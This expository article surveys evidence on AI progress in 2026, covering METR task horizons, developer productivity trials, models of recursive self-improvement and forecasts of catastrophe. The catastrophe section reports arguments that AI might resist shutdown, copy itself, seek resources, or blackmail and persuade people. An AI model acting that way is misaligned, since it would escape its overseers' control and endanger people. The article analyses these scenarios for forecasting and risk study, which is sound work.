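AI companies' internal records avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

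Under METR's formula, a success rate near one half on tasks of several hours is consistent with Naam's 16 minutes. Success falls from 46% to 35% as the length roughly doubles, which gives a slope of about 0.46. Extending that curve to shorter tasks puts 80% success at around a quarter of an hour. This crude calculation from two points almost matches the result from Naam, who also adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam's figure for Google is about nine minutes.

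Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons that today's models would probably reach on METR's test, estimated from their scores on a general index of capability. The estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Part of the gap may arise because METR times capable people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about three and four times. The remaining gap is consistent with real work being less tidy than a benchmark, but its size depends on estimated horizons that METR has not measured.

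### METR's trials with experienced developers

None of these success rates measures how much faster a skilled person works with AI. METR tested that in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. This kept them from using AI only on easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

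Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Economists whom METR consulted predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Their familiarity with the code probably contributed to the slowdown, because an expert on a project has less to gain from a system that has no information about it.

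The trial's result is now dated because it concerns tools from early 2025, when a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about one hour. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten people who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new participants. Both confidence intervals ran from a larger saving to a 9% slowdown.

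METR regards even those estimates as unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity gain. A fair comparison group becomes harder to find as developers depend more on AI.

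Studies using other methods have found larger effects, but their evidence is weaker. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those times, and the most productive days show little about ordinary ones.

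Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though colleagues at METR disagree. The argument depends on each line of code being as useful as before. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase in code is less than a threefold increase in useful programming, and programming is only part of research.

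### Famous proofs and company profits

In autumn 2026 AI proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and by the next day they had translated it into the proof-checking language Lean, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet only 37% of companies in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

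A model can fail to prove a theorem a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, since a computer can check each attempt and reject the failures. Automatic checking also makes training easier, because developers can reward a model for each correct answer and let it practise on huge numbers of problems. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

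A company has no such test for a marketing plan or a hiring decision. The reviewer and the AI both need information about the customers, the budget and what went wrong last time, and much of that is not written down. But a solver working on a mathematical conjecture needs little beyond its statement and published mathematics, so the gap in context between a model and a human expert is unusually small.

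An AI system may also be able to do a job but be too expensive to use for it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the spending level up to which AI achieves a given improvement more cheaply than people do. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two made genuine gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and none of the six had an expenditure horizon above $3,300, though stronger models have come out since.

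Firms also take time to reorganise, as Narayanan's example of factories and electric power shows. The McKinsey figure is an imperfect measure of economic change because it counts companies, giving a firm with a tiny gain the same weight as one with an enormous gain. Competition can also lead firms to pass savings on to customers, in which case AI raises output without raising profits. The survey is good evidence that most firms had not yet seen a financial return, but it does not show that the models are unable to produce one.

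### Two accurate reports that conflict

Suppose that in November 2026 a researcher at a leading AI company finds that AI completes half of the day-long research tasks that colleagues give it, while a university researcher finds that AI fails at most tasks of that length. Both keep careful records and report them honestly, but the company researcher uses a model that nobody outside the company can try.

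Another difference is that company researchers can use more AI than most academics can afford. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers there used at least $23,000 worth. Over 20 working days the median comes to $48,000, more than most academics could spend in a month even if the company sold them the same model. A company can also connect its agents to its own code and computing systems, while an academic may be using a general product with little preparation.

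An academic who studies only public models could miss the recent acceleration, even with sound methods. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from those models alone that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. METR's chart cannot supply the missing evidence, because METR does not measure every model and publishes time horizons only for public ones.

The two researchers no longer contradict each other once they state which model they used, on what tasks, at what cost and with how much human help. The best existing system can complete half of these tasks while the systems the academic can buy fail at most of them. The company researcher's claim is more useful for judging how close AI is to automating research, and the academic's is more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy this year. Specifying the claims also shows that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis while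 profits stay flat, and that a model can have a 12-hour horizon at 50% success but a horizon of little more than one hour at 80%.

More precise wording does not settle what caused the faster progress at Anthropic. METR attributes it mainly to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without AI, which no trial has measured. The academic also cannot check a company's redacted evidence, however clearly the company defines its terms, so has to decide how far to trust it.

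Researchers disagree about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's evaluations. The update includes much longer tasks and some with no automatic score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. They nevertheless rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

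## Why forecasts of the next few years diverge

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI in 2027 and those who expect it around 2040 disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not follow, since new ideas may become too hard to find or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply.

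Current versions of the argument are about whether better software alone could sustain the process with a fixed number of chips. They depend on four assumptions: AI will soon be able to do AI research, that research will make AI better in general, useful ideas won't run out too fast, and a shortage of computing power for experiments won't hold everything else back.

### Whether AI can do AI research

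AI is becoming more useful to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a low base.

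Experts have also underestimated how quickly models learn to program. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

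Replacing researchers is harder than helping them. The Decoder reports that in METR's test on the contest to train a small language model faster, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle but many were unoriginal. The human contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so part of a researcher's skill may be knowing which ideas to drop. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

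Another objection to recursive self-improvement comes from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague aims into scores that a system cannot cheat. This matters because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good scores already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open problems in mathematics it solves. This is convincing for the early stage of training, where researchers have measured progress by prediction for years. It is less convincing for abilities such as judgement, which nobody has yet managed to score well.

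Patel had made a more basic objection a year earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. This spending would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the method for general intelligence that people had sought for most of a century.

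### Whether the gains would be general

AI might speed up only the parts of AI development that it is good at. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can also help with the remaining bottleneck.

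Some experts distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement while the broad ones advance more slowly.

Patel answers that discoveries about learning tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for writing text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods also spread to other tasks. Patel therefore thinks a model with narrow research skills could help produce one with broad abilities.

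Data may be harder to improve than algorithms. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and AI cannot easily invent facts about the world. A study funded by Patel compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, as Millidge would expect. But the data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and machine learning researchers can do that work without knowing any other field.

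The study covered only public datasets for the first stage of training, so it provides little evidence about the questions and worked answers that companies buy from doctors, scientists and other specialists for later stages. If progress depends on this material, AI companies will keep needing people from outside AI research.

### How fast ideas run out

Software efficiency is how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and r is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

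Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because the easiest ideas are already used up. The workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much effort as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes only 71% as long and progress speeds up. If r is 1, the effort needed and the number of researchers both double, so the pace stays constant. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long, so progress slows. The table assumes for illustration that the first doubling takes three months.

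| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 months | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 2.9 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 256 years |

When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date, which is impossible, so some physical limit must take over before then. When r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration would look much like steady growth for the first couple of years. Thinking that r is above 1 is therefore not enough reason on its own to expect a decade of progress in six months.

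The middle value in the table, r = 1.07, is an actual estimate from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Its 95% interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, includes values that would produce either a fast explosion or a quick fade.

Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same figure with a simple calculation. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both have roughly tripled each year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. But other estimates of efficiency growth at the scale of the leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, r would be between about 0.8 and 2.1. Some estimates cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process, so part of this range comes from measuring different things.

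Tadepalli also questions the assumption that AI researchers are interchangeable. Simple models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and argues that an explosion needs fast enough progress on both efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Unless AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, those tasks will hold up everything else.

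An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is so close to half mostly because researchers know little about r. Efficiency progresses more slowly than the share of tasks in 80% of the simulations. In the fifth of simulations where efficiency progresses slowest, none produces an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth where it progresses fastest. The share of tasks looks like the smaller obstacle, but that estimate relies on METR's time horizons and is subject to the same uncertainties.

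Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers say a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which would be about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

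That conclusion depends on r, because the 15% threshold assumes r is 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last, so the most recent points could already exceed the threshold even though the average does not.

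### When computing power becomes the limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. A common way to describe how the two combine is

Y = (0.5 L^q + 0.5 K^q)^(1/q)

where Y is research output, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. The number q describes how well one can replace the other. If L and K are both 1, Y is 1 too, whatever the value of q.

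If q is negative and K stays at 1, Y approaches a maximum of 0.5^(1/q) as L grows without limit, because L^q shrinks towards zero. For q = −1 that maximum is 2, so an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would only double the speed of research. For q = −0.25 the maximum is 16, but a thousand times as much labour would speed up research only about eightfold. If q is zero or positive, there is no maximum.

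Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so companies should have shifted strongly towards computing if it is a good substitute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu found that they had. Their estimate corresponds to a q of about 0.6, which would mean no limit on the speed-up.

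Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption by counting the near-frontier experiments that a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. The leading models had grown much larger over the same years, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing power than before. This change reversed the result, and extra labour without extra experiments now added nothing, which means a maximum speed-up of 1.

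These two results cover nearly the whole range of possible answers. Both come from the same 27 data points, and neither uses direct figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, the error doesn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the years, the error could badly distort the second result. Tadepalli's 49% does not help here either, because that model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need.

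People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas and test them on small models before trying them on large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a one-off improvement of this kind does not change whether an explosion happens. For that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how ideas will work on large models from tests on small ones.

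The training run may also need more chips. In research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and colleagues find that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. With a fixed number of chips, companies might discover excellent algorithms but be unable to use them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for improvements that work at a smaller scale.

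In practice companies will keep buying chips, and the revenue from better AI can pay for them. This wider loop is slower because it needs factories, power stations and public consent. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

In their November 2026 conversation with Patel, Erdil described the disputed scenario as ten years of progress in about six months, with fixed chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data. The loop would have to continue while efficiency rose by many factors of ten. Erdil gives this no more than a 10–20% chance because the evidence that the loop would run that long seems too weak. That reading is reasonable given how widely the estimates of r and q vary.

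Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole AI research process in 2027, but says it may take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something new, to disappear fairly quickly. Patel's 2025 objection does not worry people who hold this view, because automated researchers would not need to learn like children to discover how to build machines that do.

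Small differences over each part of the argument can produce a large difference in the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four conditions an 84% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together a chance of about 50% (0.84⁴). At 67% each, the result is about 20%, and at 56% each, it is about 10%. Two people could therefore read every piece of evidence similarly and still be as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil.

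Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, the sceptic, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those would be remarkable achievements, but they would not count in Kokotajlo's favour, because Erdil predicted them too.

### Two reasons to expect slower change

LeCun accepts much less of the argument. He says language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person or animal predict what an action will do before trying it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this objection, because finding them took long chains of reasoning towards a goal. But they are poor evidence about the physical world, where nobody can write down all the rules. Robotics supports LeCun. As Patel pointed out in 2025, people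 can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after little practice, so the hardware is good enough and what the robots lack is the ability to learn.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, an intelligence explosion could happen. AI research takes place mostly on computers, and a language model might be good enough at it to find the different design that LeCun thinks is necessary. His objection would defeat the argument for an intelligence explosion only if AI research requires the abilities he says language models lack. It may well require some of them, since choosing an experiment means predicting what it will show.

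Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between advancing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, and Narayanan kept to that timetable in the 2026 keynote.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker for the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model the day it finishes training without persuading a regulator. The feedback loop needs only a handful of such companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. A model learns to do many jobs well only from real use, and companies cannot collect that experience faster than customers adopt the product. Whether this would slow research on AI itself depends on how much progress relies on outside data.

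### What changed minds in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 it moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034, and Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, The Independent reported. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods, partly because nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a programmer.

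The next revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

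Their main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

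Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to extrapolate, and most of the dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share much of their data. Several use METR's estimate, and others rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity or on Anthropic's account of how much work it has automated. The team published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

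A speed-up of 1.7 times also does not show how much further research can accelerate. In the formula for research output, it could mean that AI has multiplied research labour by 5.7 with q at −1, so research can never go much faster because the maximum speed-up is 2 times. It could equally mean that AI has multiplied labour by 3.1 with q at −0.25, and most of the possible acceleration is still to come. METR reported no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

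Faster progress could also have other causes. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures combined, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several things changed at about the same time. For example, companies used more computing power to answer each question and relied more on training by trial and reward.

Mowshowitz took the METR report more calmly than most and thought many people were only catching up with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and recommends plans that work whether or not it arrives that year.

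Later in the month, OpenAI published a second kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive models predict OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, which means it gave the correct next token, a word or part of a word, a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%. Once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, it began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

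In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. The standard laws relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown, so the acceleration needs an explanation, but it does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A sevenfold increase from such a low rate is less dramatic than it sounds. The models also became far more capable in those years through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

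The record also has technical weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons between its earlier and later models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The record is also weak evidence for a feedback loop. OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR, by contrast, attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

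Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel thinks that within about a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI could improve as much as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Patel still believes that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit Patel's videos. But Patel now thinks this weakness matters less, because skill at measurable research tasks may be enough for AI to transform AI research. Patel used to think that AI would first have to learn as people do.

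The example of mathematics only partly supports this. Unlike checking a proof, testing an idea about AI often requires an expensive experiment, and Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. If chips limit how many experiments can be run, a large number of good ideas would have to wait to be tested.

### From capability to economic growth

Economists who agree about what AI can do may still forecast different growth rates, because they expect firms to adopt it at different speeds. Suppose AI could do a fifth of all the work in the economy for nothing, and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining four-fifths. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output would rise by a quarter, since 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25. That would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over ten years, but less than 0.6 points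 if it took 40 years, as long as factories took to adapt to electric power.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that, like McKinsey's survey of profits, found little effect from AI so far. Nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Growth at that rate can pay for many chips long before it shows up in national statistics, so weak economic growth is poor evidence against rapid progress inside the companies.

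Rapid progress inside AI companies is also poor evidence of an economic boom. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. Faster progress in narrow abilities could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields barely change.

AI's effect on growth depends heavily on the last few tasks it cannot do. On the same assumptions as before, free AI labour in half of all work would double output. In 90% of work it would raise output tenfold, and in 99% a hundredfold. Two forecasters who agree that AI will soon do most office work can therefore differ enormously about growth if one thinks a tenth of all work will still need people and the other thinks almost none will.

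## Why estimates of catastrophe differ

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree greatly about how dangerous it will be. In spring 2023, the median estimate among a group of AI sceptics was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Among a group of people concerned about AI, it was 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times as high. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together to find out why they disagreed.

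### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters barely persuaded each other about AI. Critics suggested the participants had spent too little time on the subject or had not heard the best arguments. The institute therefore tried again over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them.

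The institute chose participants who were likely to disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. For the concerned group, the institute wanted 11 people who would probably give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The gap between the groups therefore does not show how common either view is among experts.

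The project also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, so it would count only if the survivors never recovered. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count, although AI Impacts' question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" would include it.

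Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, three of the six attributed this to the attention that governments and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, so even this small convergence owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Estimates also varied widely within each group. At the end, the most worried sceptic estimated 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group estimated 2.4%.

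Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the estimates differ. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

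Similar results occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, while 24% said nobody had and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news to go on.

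Expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the gap either. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising. The one expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test environment. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Several events together might close more, but nobody forecast combinations.

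### Four steps from capability to catastrophe

The groups' long-run expectations differed much more. Their arguments have roughly four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, it has goals that conflict with human survival, it gains the power to act on them, and society fails to stop it. As with the four conditions for an intelligence explosion, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. The figures below are invented, but their products are close to the two groups' medians.

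| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Concerned | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond human ability by 2100 | 85% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Goals that conflict with human survival | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Power to act on those goals | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| All four | 21% | 0.1% | 214 |

The two people in the table differ by at most a factor of seven on any one step, but their totals differ by a factor of more than 200. A disagreement this large may not come from a single decisive mistake.

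**AI far beyond human ability.** Both groups expected AI to do nearly all mental work by 2100, but the sceptics thought the remaining tasks could take much longer, just as the last difficult situations have for self-driving cars. The sceptics also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones. Concerned participants replied that AI would not need robots if it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

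Disagreement about whether AI systems' goals would conflict with people's probably accounts for much of the gap between concerned participants and sceptics. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through people's deliberate misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. The groups therefore disagree much more about what AI systems would do on their own than about how people would misuse them.

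The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as more resources and not being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but said that theory alone did not make it likely. They argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that systems that learn from human data may pick up human values. One sceptic, identified only as Blake, noted that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to exterminate them all.

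The cockroach example is a good reply to the claim that a more powerful species will want to destroy weaker ones, but a weaker reply to the concerned group's other argument, that AI could kill people as a side effect of taking land, energy and materials for its own purposes. Humans have destroyed many species without meaning to. The argument about human data is also uncertain, because a system could imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it, and then act differently in an unfamiliar situation.

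Participants disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. The sceptics stressed how widely people are scattered. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town reachable only by air or sea. Another noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in the countryside, enough on their own to keep humanity above the project's threshold of a million. Concerned participants replied that a far more intelligent system could reshape the world first, and would find methods that people cannot imagine. That may be true, but the same reply could be made to any practical obstacle, so it is hard to test.

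The institute also asked about a less complete disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of people within five years. The sceptics' median estimate rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the two medians still differed 32-fold on this question.

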